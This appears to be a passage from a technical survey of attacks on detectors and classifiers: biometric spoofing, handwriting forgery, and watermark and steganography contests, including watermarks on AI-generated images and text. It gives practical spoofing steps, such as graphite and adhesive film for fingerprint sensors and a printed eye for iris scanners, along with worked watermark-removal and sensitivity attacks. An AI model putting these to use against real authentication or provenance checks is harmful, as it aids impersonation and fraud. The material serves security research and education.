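| Optical fingerprint | 2 | Silicone casts; lifted prints under a strong lamp |
| Thermal fingerprint | 1 | Silicone casts, with practice |
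| Iris | 1 | A printed photograph of an eye, with a hole for the pupil |
| Face | 1 | Photographs and a short video on a laptop screen |

On the capacitive readers, an attacker sometimes needed no copy of the fingerprint. These sensors measure small differences in electrical capacitance between the ridges of a finger, which touch the sensor, and the valleys, which don't. The last user's finger leaves grease on the sensor in the pattern of its ridges. When a tester breathed on the sensor, moisture condensed on it, the capacitance changed, and the old print reappeared on the computer's screen. This worked only occasionally. On the Siemens mouse, dusting the grease with graphite powder, stretching adhesive film over the sensor and pressing gently worked almost every time if the print was good. Prints that the testers lifted from drinking glasses and CDs with the same powder and film also had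 a high success rate.

The thermal sensor resisted both methods because no complete print remains on it. It is a strip about half a centimetre wide, and the user sweeps a finger across it. The testers had to use silicone, which they found considerably more work. They made their silicone casts the easier way, from the fingers of willing colleagues, and assumed that a thief could make a mould from a picture of a print.

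The optical and thermal readers also accepted silicone fingers at enrolment. Anyone holding the silicone finger could then log in, and so could the person whose finger it copied. The iris scanner had the same fault. An attacker can therefore add a false template to the database by presenting a fake at the sensor, without any direct access to the database.

The tests were informal, and the magazine seldom reported the number of attempts. The manufacturers said that none of the products was meant for high security. The magazine's claim to have fooled every system it tested is overstated, because the testers gave up on two fingerprint readers for pocket computers. Those readers worked so badly that registered users sometimes needed 30 attempts, while a stranger's fingertip might be accepted immediately. For the other nine systems, however, a single success is enough to disprove the belief that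 a sensor accepts only living people.

### Liveness detection and the replies to it

Manufacturers responded with liveness detection, a check that the sample comes from a living person at the sensor. The check might test for warmth, a pulse, sweat, or movements that a photograph can't make.

Cognitec, the maker of the face recognition program that c't tested, had already built in such a check as an option. With the check off, the testers logged in by holding up a laptop that displayed a picture of the user. They had secretly taken three pictures of him with a digital camera, and needed only two. With the check on, every still picture failed, so they filmed a registered user turning his head slightly to the left and right, and played back the clip. The program looked for brief movement and made only simple calculations about the head's three-dimensional shape, so it accepted the clip. The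 check also meant that the program seldom recognised honest users straight away.

The iris scanner did not respond to pictures on a screen, which reflected too much light, or to ordinary printouts. The testers noticed that its own photographs always showed a bright spot in the middle of the pupil, and that its software had to find the pupil before it could measure the iris. A tester therefore held a sharp print of somebody else's eye in front of his own, with a small hole for his pupil to show through. The scanner then found a real pupil and measured the printed iris around it. A thin cast worn over a real finger works on the same principle, since the finger underneath is warm and has a pulse.

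Nobody puts a finger down exactly the same way twice, and Siemens tried to use this to detect reused prints. According to the company, its software compared the position and angle of each new print with those of the last one and rejected a match that was too close. This should have stopped old prints left on the sensor and replayed recordings. The testers still got in with old prints, and Siemens could not explain why.

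A liveness check is another classifier, with its own threshold and its own two kinds of error. As an invented example, suppose the check wrongly rejects 3% of living users, and the matcher wrongly rejects 2% of those who remain. Together they reject 1 − 0.97 × 0.98, or about 5% of genuine attempts. Suppose also that the check misses 10% of fakes, and that 80% of the fakes it misses match the template. Then 8% of attacks succeed, and an attacker allowed three independent attempts gets in with probability 1 − 0.92³, or about 22%. A designer therefore can't judge the check without knowing how many attempts the system allows and how much inconvenience its users will accept.

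### What the false accept rate leaves out

Before these attacks, manufacturers mostly supported their claims of security with the false accept rate. Adler (2007), in a chapter on the security of biometric systems, pointed out that this rate measures resistance to "zero-effort" attackers, people who present their own trait and hope. Written out, it is

false accept rate = P(match score ≥ threshold | the sample comes from a random stranger)

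whereas a bank or an employer wants to know

attack success rate = P(match score ≥ threshold | the sample comes from someone copying this user)

Knowing how often a sensor accepts strangers is not enough to calculate how often it accepts fakes. A fingerprint reader might accept only one stranger in a million but every good cast of the owner's finger. A stricter threshold helps much more against strangers, whose scores are mostly low, than against a good cast, which scores nearly as high as the finger it came from. A threshold strict enough to exclude the cast would often exclude the owner too. The c't testers remarked that a hacker is unlikely to gather a thousand people in the hope that the system will mistake one of them for someone else.

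Even for strangers, the rate is only an average, and users differ. Doddington, Liggett and colleagues (1998), in *SHEEP, GOATS, LAMBS and WOLVES*, studied these differences in speaker verification, where a program decides whether a voice belongs to the person it claims to be. They used four animals to describe how speakers affect the errors:

- Sheep are the ordinary majority, for whom the system works normally.
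- Goats are hard to recognise, and so account for a large share of false rejections.
- Lambs are easy to imitate: a randomly chosen speaker is unusually likely to pass as one of them.
- Wolves are good at imitating: the system is unusually likely to accept their speech as someone else's.

The data came from NIST's 1998 evaluation on recorded telephone conversations. Doddington and his co-workers used only women's voices and one type of microphone, so that differences between telephones would not be mistaken for differences between people. The official evaluation had compared each recording with only ten speakers' models, so they reran a system from MIT Lincoln Laboratory on every combination of recording and model. This gave 399,462 trials in which the voice and the model belonged to different people.

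They then tested the assumption that speakers do not differ. If a woman's identity made no difference, her average score against her own model would vary only by chance, and so would the scores of strangers against her model, or hers against theirs. They rejected all three forms at the 1% significance level, so speakers do differ in the ways that the labels goat, lamb and wolf describe. But they found no distinct cluster of lambs, and concluded that people more likely vary by degrees than fall into separate groups.

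In the best-known result, the most goat-like quarter of 39 speakers produced 75% of the false rejections. That percentage deserves some caution because it is based on about five errors at most. The threshold rejected 1% of genuine attempts, and the whole data set contained only 535 of them. The significance tests are better evidence because they use all the scores.

Lambs, the users whom others easily match, matter more to an attacker than goats, whom the system often fails to recognize. Suppose 100 users have an average false accept rate of 1%. Strangers might match 95 of them 0.1% of the time and the other five 18.1% of the time. An attacker who can identify those five, perhaps by trial and error, would be accepted far more often than 1% of the time. Doddington and colleagues warned of this danger and of attackers recruiting wolves, people who are unusually likely to be accepted as someone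 else. But none of their speakers was trying to sound like anybody else, so the study measures accidental resemblance, not deliberate mimicry.

### Training people to forge handwriting

Ballard, Monrose and Lopresti, in *Biometric Authentication Revisited* (2006), measured how much effort helps an impostor forge handwriting, which takes skill instead of an artefact. Fifty people wrote two-word phrases on tablet computers, which recorded the pen's movement as well as the shape of the writing. The study collected 11,038 samples over two months, with prizes for the most consistent writers and the best forgers.

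The verification system was simple. It computed 36 features from each sample, 15 of them spatial, such as measures of the writing's shape, and 21 temporal, such as measures of the pen's speed. For each feature, the template stored a range that ran from the lowest to the highest value in the owner's enrolment samples, plus a margin at both ends:

lower limit = minimum − De, upper limit = maximum + De

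Here D is the maximum minus the minimum plus 1, and e is a tolerance set for that feature. When someone wrote the phrase, the system counted the features that fell outside their ranges and accepted the writer if the count was no higher than a threshold.

The researchers then tested the same system against increasingly capable opponents and reported the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where false accepts and false rejects are equally common.

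| Source of the forgeries | Equal error rate |
|---|---|
| Other users' ordinary writing of the phrase | 5.5% |
| People who had seen a picture of the target's writing | 6.0% |
| People who had watched a replay of the pen's movement | 7.9% |
| Trained forgers | 20.6% |
| A program that assembled the target's letters | 27.4% |

The first row shows the usual test, and its 5.5% error rate was in line with published systems of the time. The rate for trained forgers is almost four times as high. At the corresponding threshold, the system would also reject legitimate users about one time in five, which is too often for practical use. Loosening the threshold to reject fewer of them would let in even more forgeries.

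Seeing the target's writing did little to help untrained people forge it. At some thresholds they did worse than people with a similar style who wrote the phrase in their own hand, because concentrating on the forgery made their writing unnatural. The system's design may also have held them back, since the researchers had chosen its features partly by how often these same people failed to reproduce them.

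For the trained group, the researchers picked nine people who had shown some talent and assigned three each to cursive, block and mixed writing. They explained what such systems measure and let the forgers compare their attempts with a replay of the target's pen strokes, save the ones they liked and submit the best. After less than two hours of training, the forgers' success rates at a threshold that allowed seven errors had risen by 47 percentage points for mixed writing, 34 for block and 18 for cursive. These gains are measured against the same people's earlier attempts, so talent alone doesn't explain them.

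The researchers drew 60% of their targets from the ten users who were easiest to forge, which could have inflated the equal error rate. But attackers would choose such targets too, and correcting for this choice only lowered the rate from 20.6% to 20.0%.

The program needed no talent. It worked from a small set of other phrases that the target had written:

1. It picked out single letters and short runs of letters that together spelled the target phrase.
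2. It lined them up and spaced them in the way usual for people with that style of writing.
3. It decided which letters to join, and filled in the pauses and pen lifts, from the habits of the same group.

On average, each forgery used fewer than seven of the target's samples, and the pieces were less than two letters long. The program did not select its best attempts, so 27.4% may understate what it could do. But the attacker had to know the phrase and have recordings of the target's pen in motion. He would also need a way to feed the forged strokes into the system. This is easier when a program turns handwriting into an encryption key, because an attacker who has the encrypted data can try unlimited forgeries on his own computer.

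Lopresti and Raim, in *The Effectiveness of Generative Attacks on an Online Handwriting Biometric*, had already examined an attacker who uses a model of the target's handwriting to search methodically for an input that passes. Ballard, Lopresti and Monrose, who had trained the forgers, later removed the need to record the target's pen movements. In *Evaluating the Security of Handwriting Biometrics*, they combined handwriting samples on paper with typical pen movements from the general population, and reported accurate models of a target's handwriting. Results for synthetic voices were mixed at the time. One small experiment found them ineffective against speaker verification, while another easily defeated the system it tested.

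Feedback also helps human forgers. *An assessment of dynamic signature forgery creation* gave forgers the match scores for their attempts from a commercial signature program. They improved over time on simple signatures, but their progress on complex ones was irregular.

### Testing with artefacts, morphs and injected video

The international standard ISO/IEC 30107-3 describes how to evaluate presentation attack detection, the current term for liveness checks and similar defences. A laboratory tests the detector on both artefacts and genuine people, and reports its misses separately for each kind of artefact, because a combined figure can hide a serious weakness. A detector that stopped every printed photograph but no silicone masks would miss only half of an equal mixture, yet an attacker who knew this could evade it every time by using a mask. In 2023 NIST published a test of 82 programs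 that look for presentation attacks in ordinary images and video of faces. Some could catch two or three kinds of attack, but none caught every kind.

Remote identity checks have also made the replay attack at point 2 more practical. When a bank asks a new customer to film his face with his own phone, he controls the link between the camera and the software, so he can send a recorded or computer-generated video in place of the camera's picture. No artefact appears before the lens, so a good result in a presentation attack test is weak evidence that a system can resist this attack. In 2024, the European standards body CEN published a separate specification for testing defences against injected data.

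Face morphing attacks the enrolment step instead. A morph is a blend of two people's photographs that a face matcher will accept as either of them. If a passport office accepts one from an applicant, both people may be able to travel on the same passport. Staff may not notice, since people are poor at comparing strangers' faces with photographs. A liveness check at the border does not detect the fraud, because the second traveller shows the camera his own living face.

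NIST issued guidance on detecting morphs in August 2025. Some detectors that examine a single photograph caught nearly all morphs made with software they had been trained on, but well under half of those made with unfamiliar software. Comparing the suspect photograph with a second one taken under supervision gave more consistent results. Border posts can take that second photograph when the traveller arrives, but a passport office that accepts pictures by post or online often has only the submitted photograph.

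## Watermarks and hidden messages as contests with a detector

Watermark detectors faced determined attackers before most learned classifiers did. In the 1990s, film studios and record companies hoped that these hidden marks would limit piracy. The consortium behind the DVD wanted commercial films to carry a mark meaning "never copy" and television broadcasts to carry one meaning "copy once only". A recorder would check for the mark before copying. Like a spam filter, it would make a yes-or-no decision about an input that its opponent could alter. The pirate was better placed than the spammer because he had the marked film, unlimited time to edit it, and a detector at home to test the result.

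In *Attacks on Copyright Marking Systems* (1998), the Cambridge researchers Petitcolas, Anderson and Kuhn set out to break the first generation of these schemes. They followed the example of cryptography, where designers learned to build strong ciphers after others had broken many weak ones.

### How a correlation detector works

A simple watermark adds a faint random pattern to a picture. Number the pixels from 1 to N, and let x₁, x₂ and so on be their brightness after subtracting the picture's average. A secret key generates the pattern w, which has a value of +1 or −1 for each pixel. To mark the picture, the owner adds a small multiple of the pattern to it. The detector then computes

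c(x) = (x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + x_Nw_N) / N

and reports a watermark if c(x) is at least some threshold τ. The sum is the inner product of the picture and the pattern, and it measures how strongly the two are correlated. This is a linear classifier, like Graham's spam filter, except that the owner draws the weights at random instead of learning them from examples.

Suppose a picture has 512 × 512 pixels, whose brightness typically differs from the average by about 50 on a scale of 0 to 255. In an unmarked picture the positive and negative terms nearly cancel, so c(x) differs from zero by only about 50/512, or 0.1. Adding the pattern at a strength of one brightness level, which nobody would notice, raises c(x) by 1. A threshold of 0.5 therefore separates marked from unmarked pictures, with about one false positive in six million unmarked pictures. Random noise hardly affects the result, because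 it cancels in the same way. Military radio engineers had used the same principle since the 1950s to resist jamming.

The detector has to line up the pattern with the picture. If a pirate shifts the picture sideways by one pixel, the detector multiplies each trace of the mark by the wrong element of the pattern. The products are as often negative as positive, so the mark's contribution falls from 1 to almost 0. Engineers call this a loss of synchronisation.

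The detector could try all 262,144 possible shifts of the picture, but each attempt gives an unmarked picture another chance to score above 0.5 by accident. The false positive rate could therefore rise to about 4% unless the owner also raised the threshold. A pirate can also make changes other than shifting the whole picture.

### StirMark and the mosaic attack

Petitcolas and colleagues first attacked the synchronisation of audio watermarks. They cut a recording into chunks of 500 samples and deleted or duplicated one sample at random in each chunk. After filtering, the change was almost imperceptible even in classical music, but a detector could no longer find the samples that carried the mark. They did the same to a picture marked with a program called SysCoP by deleting some columns of pixels and duplicating others. SysCoP's detector had detected the mark with complete certainty before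 the attack and found none afterwards.

Most commercial picture watermarks survived a single simple change, such as a rotation or a resizing. The researchers therefore wrote StirMark, a free program that combines several changes, each too small to notice:

1. It moves the picture's corners slightly at random, which stretches, shears, shifts or rotates the whole picture.
2. It bends the picture, most at the centre and hardly at all at the edges, and adds a fine ripple with some randomness.
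3. It works out new pixel values for the distorted picture and adds a small, smooth error like a scanner's.
4. It compresses the result as a JPEG of medium quality.

To undo this, a detector would have to search for a different displacement in each part of the picture. The attacker needs neither the key nor any feedback from the detector.

StirMark also defeated a respected method from the electronics company NEC. The method describes a picture as a sum of wave patterns and alters the 1,000 strongest, on the theory that a pirate can't damage those without spoiling the picture. Its detector measures how similar the extracted mark is to the original. In the published example, StirMark reduced the similarity from 21.08 to 3.74, well below the threshold. Some of the mark remained, because on NEC's scale an unrelated mark would score 3.74 or more only about once in 10,000 trials. But an owner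 who lowered the threshold to 3.74 and searched millions of pictures would accuse hundreds of innocent people.

| Scheme | What defeated it |
|---|---|
| SysCoP | Deleted and duplicated columns; StirMark |
| NEC's method | StirMark |
| JK PGS and SureSign | StirMark |
| PictureMarc | StirMark; cutting up the picture; a flaw in its password check |
| Echo hiding (sound) | Finding the echoes and cancelling them |

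According to Markus Kuhn's web page *StirMark*, the program made marks unrecognisable "more or less reliably" for every watermarking tool its creators could find. That wording allows for some failures, and the 1998 paper claims only that the attacks defeated most schemes. Petitcolas and Anderson (1999), in *Evaluation of copyright marking systems*, proposed turning the attacks into a standard test so that buyers could compare products.

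The mosaic attack, aimed at a commercial service that searched the web for watermarked pictures, changes no pixels. The pirate cuts a picture into small pieces and writes a web page that places them side by side, so a browser displays the original. The search program downloads each piece separately, and a piece may be too small to hold a readable mark. *The information hiding homepage*, Petitcolas's site, put the usual limit at about 100 × 100 pixels. His demonstration needed only six pieces to hide a 350 × 280 picture marked with PictureMarc. Like the spammers who split words with invisible HTML comments, he exploited a difference between what the detector reads and what a person sees.

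Other attacks undermined the mark as proof of ownership. PictureMarc, which came with Adobe Photoshop, protected each user's identity with a two-digit password. An anonymous programmer used a debugger to disable the password check, after which anyone could replace the owner's mark. Scott Craver and his co-workers found a way to confuse a court about who owned a work while leaving the owner's mark in place. Suppose the owner publishes d + w, the document plus his mark. A pirate subtracts his own mark w′ and claims that d + w − w′ is the original, so the published version appears to contain the pirate's mark as well. Petitcolas and colleagues thought that a trusted record of who registered a work first would settle such disputes better than a cleverer mark.

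In 1997 the record industry asked for a watermark that would survive a long list of distortions and carry 20 bits a second. Petitcolas and colleagues concluded that no system could meet all these demands. The designer has to choose a mark before the pirate chooses a distortion, so the pirate can tailor the distortion to the scheme. Petitcolas and colleagues left open whether any scheme could survive this.

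### The SDMI challenge

In September 2000 the Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI), a group of record and electronics companies, publicly invited anyone to defeat six protection technologies, four of them watermarks. For each watermark, contestants received one song both with and without the mark, and a second song only with the mark. They had about three weeks to remove the mark from the second song and could submit their attempts to an online checker.

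Craver, Wu and colleagues (2001), a team from Princeton, Rice and Xerox, described their attacks in *Reading Between the Lines*. By comparing the two versions of a song, they found that one technology added very short echoes, and they located a patent for a similar method. Petitcolas and colleagues had already shown how to attack this kind of mark. An echo with delay τ puts a regular ripple on the sound's spectrum. An attacker can work out τ from the ripple's spacing, then estimate the echo and subtract it. The team defeated another watermark by slowly varying the timing of the music, much as the earlier attack on sound had done. They reported that the checker accepted their attacks on all four watermarks.

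The organisers had kept the methods secret, which delayed the team by only a few weeks. The pairs of marked and unmarked songs made the work much easier, but a real pirate could have obtained such pairs if a company reissued an old recording with a mark. After the recording industry threatened legal action, the team withdrew its paper from the Information Hiding Workshop in April 2001 and published it that August.

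### Steganalysis and the trained detector

Steganography hides the existence of a message, whereas a watermark's existence may be public. In *The Prisoners' Problem and the Subliminal Channel*, Gustavus Simmons (1984) imagined two prisoners who want to plan an escape. The warden carries their letters but reads them first, and will stop the correspondence if he suspects a hidden message. A passive warden only reads the letters, while an active one also alters them to destroy any hidden message. Anderson and Petitcolas (1998), in *On the Limits of Steganography*, stressed this difference because a message has to survive distortion only if the warden is active.

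In steganalysis, the passive warden uses a classifier to separate files with hidden messages from files without them, and the prisoners try to evade the classifier.

Many early programs hid a message in the lowest bit of each pixel's brightness. This changes 100 to 101 or 101 to 100, for example, but never 101 to 102. Andreas Westfeld and Andreas Pfitzmann showed in *Attacks on Steganographic Systems* (1999) that the method leaves a statistical trace. Suppose a picture has 900 pixels of brightness 100 and 700 of brightness 101. An encrypted message consists of apparently random bits, so after a full-length message has replaced the lowest bits, each value occurs about 800 times. A chi-square test detects this by adding up

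(a − b)² / (a + b)

over all such pairs, where a and b are the two counts. This pair contributes 25 before embedding and probably about 1 afterwards. A suspiciously small total therefore suggests a message. The test works poorly on a short message scattered over a large picture, since most pairs then keep their natural counts.

A test of this kind requires an analyst to find the flaw in each hiding program. In *Detecting Hidden Messages Using Higher-Order Statistics and Support Vector Machines* (2002), Siwei Lyu and Hany Farid instead trained a classifier on pictures with and without hidden messages, using 72 statistics computed from each picture. People hiding messages then also had to evade learned classifiers.

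In 2010, Tomáš Pevný, Tomáš Filler and Patrick Bas designed HUGO ("highly undetectable steganography"), a method for hiding messages in images. The best detectors of the time counted how often particular differences between neighbouring pixels occurred together. HUGO scores each pixel by how much changing it would disturb such counts, so changes in a smooth sky score higher than changes in grass or gravel. A coding method then finds the set of changes with the lowest total score that encodes the message, and lets the recipient read it without knowing which pixels changed.

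The detectors could use only several hundred counts, because a learner with too many features and too few examples fits chance patterns in the data. HUGO's designers didn't have to train anything, so they could preserve more than ten million counts. They reported that HUGO could hide a message seven times as long as an older method could at the same level of security.

HUGO's designers then invited others to break it in a contest called BOSS. The winning team, Jessica Fridrich's group at Binghamton, classified about 80% of the test pictures correctly, where guessing would have achieved 50%. The group trained many small classifiers on tens of thousands of new features and combined their votes. HUGO had preserved the statistics its designers expected a detector to use, and the group looked for others. The messages were long, at 0.4 bits per pixel, and shorter ones would have been harder to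 detect. HUGO is still an early example of evasion designed directly against a trained classifier's features, three years before similar attacks on deep networks became widely known.

### Whether a classifier can have a secret key

Petitcolas and colleagues criticised the programs that hid messages in every lowest bit for relying on the method staying secret. Following Kerckhoffs's principle, they wanted the secret to be a key that the owner can choose at random and replace. In a correlation detector, the key generates the pattern w. An attacker who knows everything else about the scheme still can't compute c(x), but StirMark shows that he may be able to defeat the detector without computing it.

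The term "information hiding" has two meanings in this literature. Petitcolas, Anderson and Kuhn (1999), in their survey *Information Hiding*, used it for concealing marks and messages in other data. Barreno and colleagues, in their 2006 taxonomy paper, used it for keeping details of the classifier from the attacker, as a defence against exploratory attacks. Those details can include a replaceable key, but also the choice of learning algorithm, which a defender can't easily change once it leaks.

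Shumailov, Mullins and colleagues (2018), in *The Taboo Trap*, tried to give a neural network a key. Anderson was one of the four Cambridge researchers. Each unit in a network produces a number, its activation, for every input. The method forbids some activations and treats any that occur as signs of an attack:

1. Run the training examples through the network and record the largest activation in each layer.
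2. Choose a limit for each layer from these records.
3. Train the network further, adding a penalty to its loss for each activation above the limit.
4. In use, raise the alarm if any activation exceeds its limit.

The key specifies which activations to restrict and to what ranges. A manufacturer could use different keys for its household and industrial products, so that an attack developed on one would not work on the other.

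The researchers measured how many altered pictures the trap caught among those that had fooled the network. They set the limits so that the trap wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of ordinary pictures.

| Attack | Handwritten digits | Small photographs |
|---|---|---|
| One step, faint change | 7% | 1% |
| One step, stronger change | 88% | 92% |
| Many steps (PGD) | 63–64% | 94% |
| Many steps, smallest change that works (DeepFool) | 14% | 5% |

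The trap suits cheap devices because it adds almost no computation. A rival defence, MagNet, caught every altered picture in a comparison on the digits, but needed 20% more computation. Shumailov and colleagues said that they had designed the trap to stop low-effort attacks made in bulk, and that an attacker who can refine a picture step by step can break it.

The evidence for the key is weaker than the evidence for the alarm. The researchers tried three keys on the digits. One caught 94% of the PGD attacks and another 61%, but none caught more than 12% of the DeepFool attacks. The researchers did not test an attacker who had learned one key and then attacked a network that used a different one, which is the case a key is meant to handle.

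A watermark's owner both inserts the secret pattern and looks for it, so he can choose any pattern he likes as the key. A classifier's owner lacks this advantage. The owner of a spam filter, for example, can't ask all his honest correspondents to insert a secret pattern. The word "Lisp" worked almost like such a pattern in Graham's mail, but anybody who read his essays could learn it.

### Where the two fields match and where they don't

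For years, researchers on watermarking and on attacks against machine learning invented similar methods with little contact. Quiring, Arp and Rieck (2018), in *Forgotten Siblings*, put the two fields into one notation. An attacker starts with an input x and looks for the smallest change t that produces the answer he wants:

minimise d(t) subject to f(x + t) = y*

Here d measures the size of the change. If f is a spam filter and y* is "ham", the formula describes evasion. If f is a watermark detector and y* is "no mark", it describes what watermarking researchers call an oracle attack, in which the attacker repeatedly queries the detector.

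| Learned classifier | Watermark detector |
|---|---|
| Features of an input | Pixels or sound samples |
| Evasion | Oracle attack |
| Model extraction: copying the boundary between classes | Watermark estimation: recovering the secret pattern |
| Poisoning the training data | No counterpart |
| No counterpart | Averaging many marked pictures to expose the pattern |

Quiring and colleagues tested the comparison by applying methods from each field to the other. They first used a machine-learning attack against Broken Arrows, a watermark designed for a public contest. They trained a neural network to imitate the detector, using 40,000 small pictures, half of them marked with the same key. They then used the network to guide changes to 250 marked pictures, and the real detector failed to find the watermark in any of them. The average picture quality after the attack corresponds to an error of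 about 2.7 brightness levels out of 255. Earlier researchers had broken the same scheme by hand with less damage to the pictures, but only after studying how it worked. The neural-network attack assumes that the attacker has many marked and unmarked pictures.

A defence also passed from watermarking to machine learning. Someone who tries to copy a classifier by querying it has to send many inputs close to its boundary, and watermarking researchers had built detectors that counted such queries. *Fraternal Twins* (Quiring, Arp and Rieck, 2017), an earlier version of the paper, applied the idea to decision trees, which sort inputs by a series of simple questions into final groups called leaves. An attacker copied an undefended wine-grading tree completely in 9,615 queries. The defence blocked him after 978 queries, when he had copied 11% of the leaves.

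The attacker can respond by mixing in harmless queries. When he sent 40 random queries for every real one, he still copied only 11% of the wine tree, but he copied all of the smallest tree in the study. When he knew half of the training data and used it for the harmless queries, he copied all five trees. The defence also fails if he spreads his queries over many accounts that the owner can't link to each other.

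Watermark detectors differ from learned classifiers in several ways. A classifier's decision boundary has to fit the training data, whereas a watermark's designer can shape the detector's boundary almost freely, so some watermark defences would ruin a classifier. An attacker who knows a classifier's internal workings still has to find an input that fools it, but one who knows the watermark pattern can subtract it. A traditional watermark also has no training data to poison. These differences have since become smaller, because many newer watermarks use neural networks that learn to insert and detect the mark.

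### Marks on AI-generated pictures and text

Companies that offer image generators now use watermarks to show where a picture came from. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes the system Google uses for all its generated pictures. One neural network adds an invisible mark to the finished picture, and another looks for it. By October 2025 Google had marked more than ten billion images and video frames. In August 2026 the company made its visible marks optional and kept the invisible ones, according to *Google will now allow users to remove visible watermarks from AI content* (Bonk, 2026).

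SynthID's developers trace invisible watermarking back to the information hiding researchers of the 1990s. They plan for similar attackers, who may remove or forge marks, copy the detector or extract its secrets. They write that "achieving perfect security is impossible" and aim to make the most important attacks difficult and expensive. Among other measures, they limit how many queries a user can send to the detector.

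In their published comparison, they set each detector to wrongly flag 0.1% of unmarked pictures. They also expect detectors to check most of the content people share on the web, where that rate would mean a million wrong flags for every billion unmarked pictures.

Text offers less room for a mark. In *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), John Kirchenbauer, Jonas Geiping and colleagues proposed a method that resembles a correlation detector. Before the model chooses a word, a secret key and the previous word divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, and the program favours the green ones. The detector counts them. If half the vocabulary is green, a text of T words with g green ones scores

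z = (g − T/2) / √(T/4)

A 200-word text with 130 green words scores 4.2, which would almost never happen by chance. If someone rewords it so that half of the words are green only as often as expected by chance, the count falls to about 115 and the score to 2.1, too low for a confident accusation. Google published a related method for its Gemini models in 2024.

Several recent studies tried to remove watermarks from pictures. In April 2026 a developer generated 200 plain black or white pictures with Gemini and averaged them to expose SynthID's pattern, the attack that has no counterpart in machine learning. According to Punto Informatico's *Il watermark AI di Google è stato violato?*, he admitted that he could confuse the detector but not erase the mark, and Google denied that his tool could systematically remove it. *MarkNull* (2026) makes the stronger claim that SynthID resisted one older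 attack but suffered a "catastrophic failure" against more advanced ones. That study used only 20 pictures and relied on Gemini's answers about whether it could find the mark. Even if an attack succeeded on all 20 pictures, its true success rate could still be about 86%.

*Watermarks Attack Watermarks* (2026) describes how an attacker with no special skill can erase a watermark by adding a second one. In 1997, the record industry had already asked for a mark that could survive a second one from the same system. The study also notes that in a 2024 contest, attackers who knew the watermarking method but not the key removed marks more successfully than those who knew neither. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, designers should plan for attackers who know the method.

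Attackers who can query a detector also remain a problem. *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access* (2026) discloses an attack that learns from repeated queries, and proposes combining a long-term secret with single-use secrets so that what an attacker learns from one query shouldn't help with the next. The paper claims success against its own attack.

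Forging a watermark may do more harm than removing one, because a forged mark can make a genuine photograph look artificial. Ruhr University Bochum (2025) announced that its researchers, including Quiring, could both forge and remove semantic watermarks, which the generator builds into a picture's underlying composition. Many people had believed these watermarks were especially hard to attack.

Removing a watermark can also leave evidence. *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough* (2026) treats the problem as steganalysis and trains a detector to recognise pictures that have had a watermark removed. The detector found traces of every removal method tested, including one that repaints small random patches of a picture 50 times. However, it had been trained on examples of these attacks, and someone designing a new removal tool could try to preserve the statistics it uses, as HUGO did.

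## Finding a classifier's boundary by repeated queries

In a query attack, the attacker uses a classifier's outputs to work out how it weights its features, then makes only the changes needed to defeat it. StirMark and most early spam tricks worked without such feedback.

Researchers described such attacks on watermarks in 1997, on biometrics in 1999 and on spam filters in 2004. They seem to have worked separately. Andy Adler's papers on face recognition and Lowd and Meek's papers on spam don't cite the work on watermarks, although all three groups used similar methods.

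### The sensitivity attack on watermarks

Under a plan to put a watermark detector in every DVD recorder, pirates would have had access to detectors too. Ingemar Cox and Jean-Paul Linnartz raised the problem of public detectors in *Public Watermarks and Resistance to Tampering* (1997). A manufacturer could seal the detector in a tamperproof box so that nobody could read out its secret pattern. In *Watermark estimation through detector analysis* (1998), Kalker, Linnartz and van Dijk asked whether a pirate could still deduce the pattern by observing the detector in operation, and how much effort this would take.

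He could, and fairly cheaply. Linnartz, Maes and colleagues (2002), in *Device for optically scanning a record carrier*, a patent that Philips applied for in May 1998, set out the method, which engineers call the sensitivity attack:

1. Spoil the marked picture a little at a time until the detector stops reporting the mark. The pirate can lower the contrast, or replace more and more pixels with grey.
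2. Change one pixel of this test picture and see whether the detector reports the mark again. The answer shows which way the owner altered that pixel. Repeat for every pixel.
3. Combine the answers into an estimate of the whole pattern.
4. Subtract the estimate from the undamaged marked picture, as faintly as will make the detector lose the mark.

The first step can't fail, because no reasonable detector finds a mark in a plain grey rectangle, so its answer must change somewhere along the way. The test picture may look terrible by then, but the pirate only uses it for measuring.

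A four-pixel picture can show the whole attack. Suppose the secret pattern is (+1, −1, −1, +1). The detector multiplies each pixel's brightness by the matching pattern value and reports a mark if the sum is 4 or more. The original picture, (100, 101, 99, 100), scores 0. The owner adds twice the pattern to it, so the pirate receives (102, 99, 97, 102), which scores 8. The pirate can see everything in this table except the scores.

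| What the pirate does | Picture he tests | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darkens pixel 1 by four levels, one at a time | (98, 99, 97, 102) | 4 | Mark |
| Darkens it by one more | (97, 99, 97, 102) | 3 | No mark |
| Brightens pixel 1 of this test picture | (98, 99, 97, 102) | 4 | Mark |
| Brightens pixel 2 instead | (97, 100, 97, 102) | 2 | No mark |
| Brightens pixel 3 instead | (97, 99, 98, 102) | 2 | No mark |
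| Brightens pixel 4 instead | (97, 99, 97, 103) | 4 | Mark |
| Subtracts the pattern from the marked picture | (101, 100, 98, 101) | 4 | Mark |
| Subtracts it again | (100, 101, 99, 100) | 0 | No mark |

Brightening a pixel makes the detector find the mark again only where the pattern has +1. The pirate can therefore work out that the pattern is (+1, −1, −1, +1), and after eleven queries he has the original picture.

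The method needs few queries because the score is a sum. Each pixel's effect doesn't depend on the other pixels, so the pirate can test them separately and never has to try combinations. Four pixels have 16 possible patterns and a picture of 512 × 512 has 2²⁶²¹⁴⁴, but that picture still needs only one query per pixel, plus a few to reach the threshold and a few to finish. At ten queries a second, this would take a little over seven hours. He could also stop early, because for the detector described in the last section, subtracting half of the pattern would cut the mark's contribution from 1 to 0.5, which is the threshold.

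Linnartz and van Dijk (1998), in *Analysis of the Sensitivity Attack against Electronic Watermarks in Images*, calculated that each test of the detector reveals at most one bit about the watermark. Recovering a random pattern of 262,144 signs in full therefore takes at least 262,144 answers, and the attack comes close to that minimum. Later attacks needed similarly few queries against other designs. The attack in *New sensitivity analysis attack* (2005) needs at most n + 1 operations for n components and also works on detectors more complicated than a plain correlation.

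The attack also worked on a watermark whose method the attackers did not know. In the first Break Our Watermarking System (BOWS) contest, the organisers gave researchers three marked pictures, an online detector and three months to remove the mark with as little damage as possible. In *Reverse-Engineering a Watermark Detector Using an Oracle*, Craver, Atakli and Yu (2007) describe feeding the detector specially made pictures to learn how it worked. Their entry kept the highest average picture quality in the first phase. Westfeld (2006) reported that a specialised sensitivity attack was one of two approaches that worked well for him.

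### Climbing towards a face

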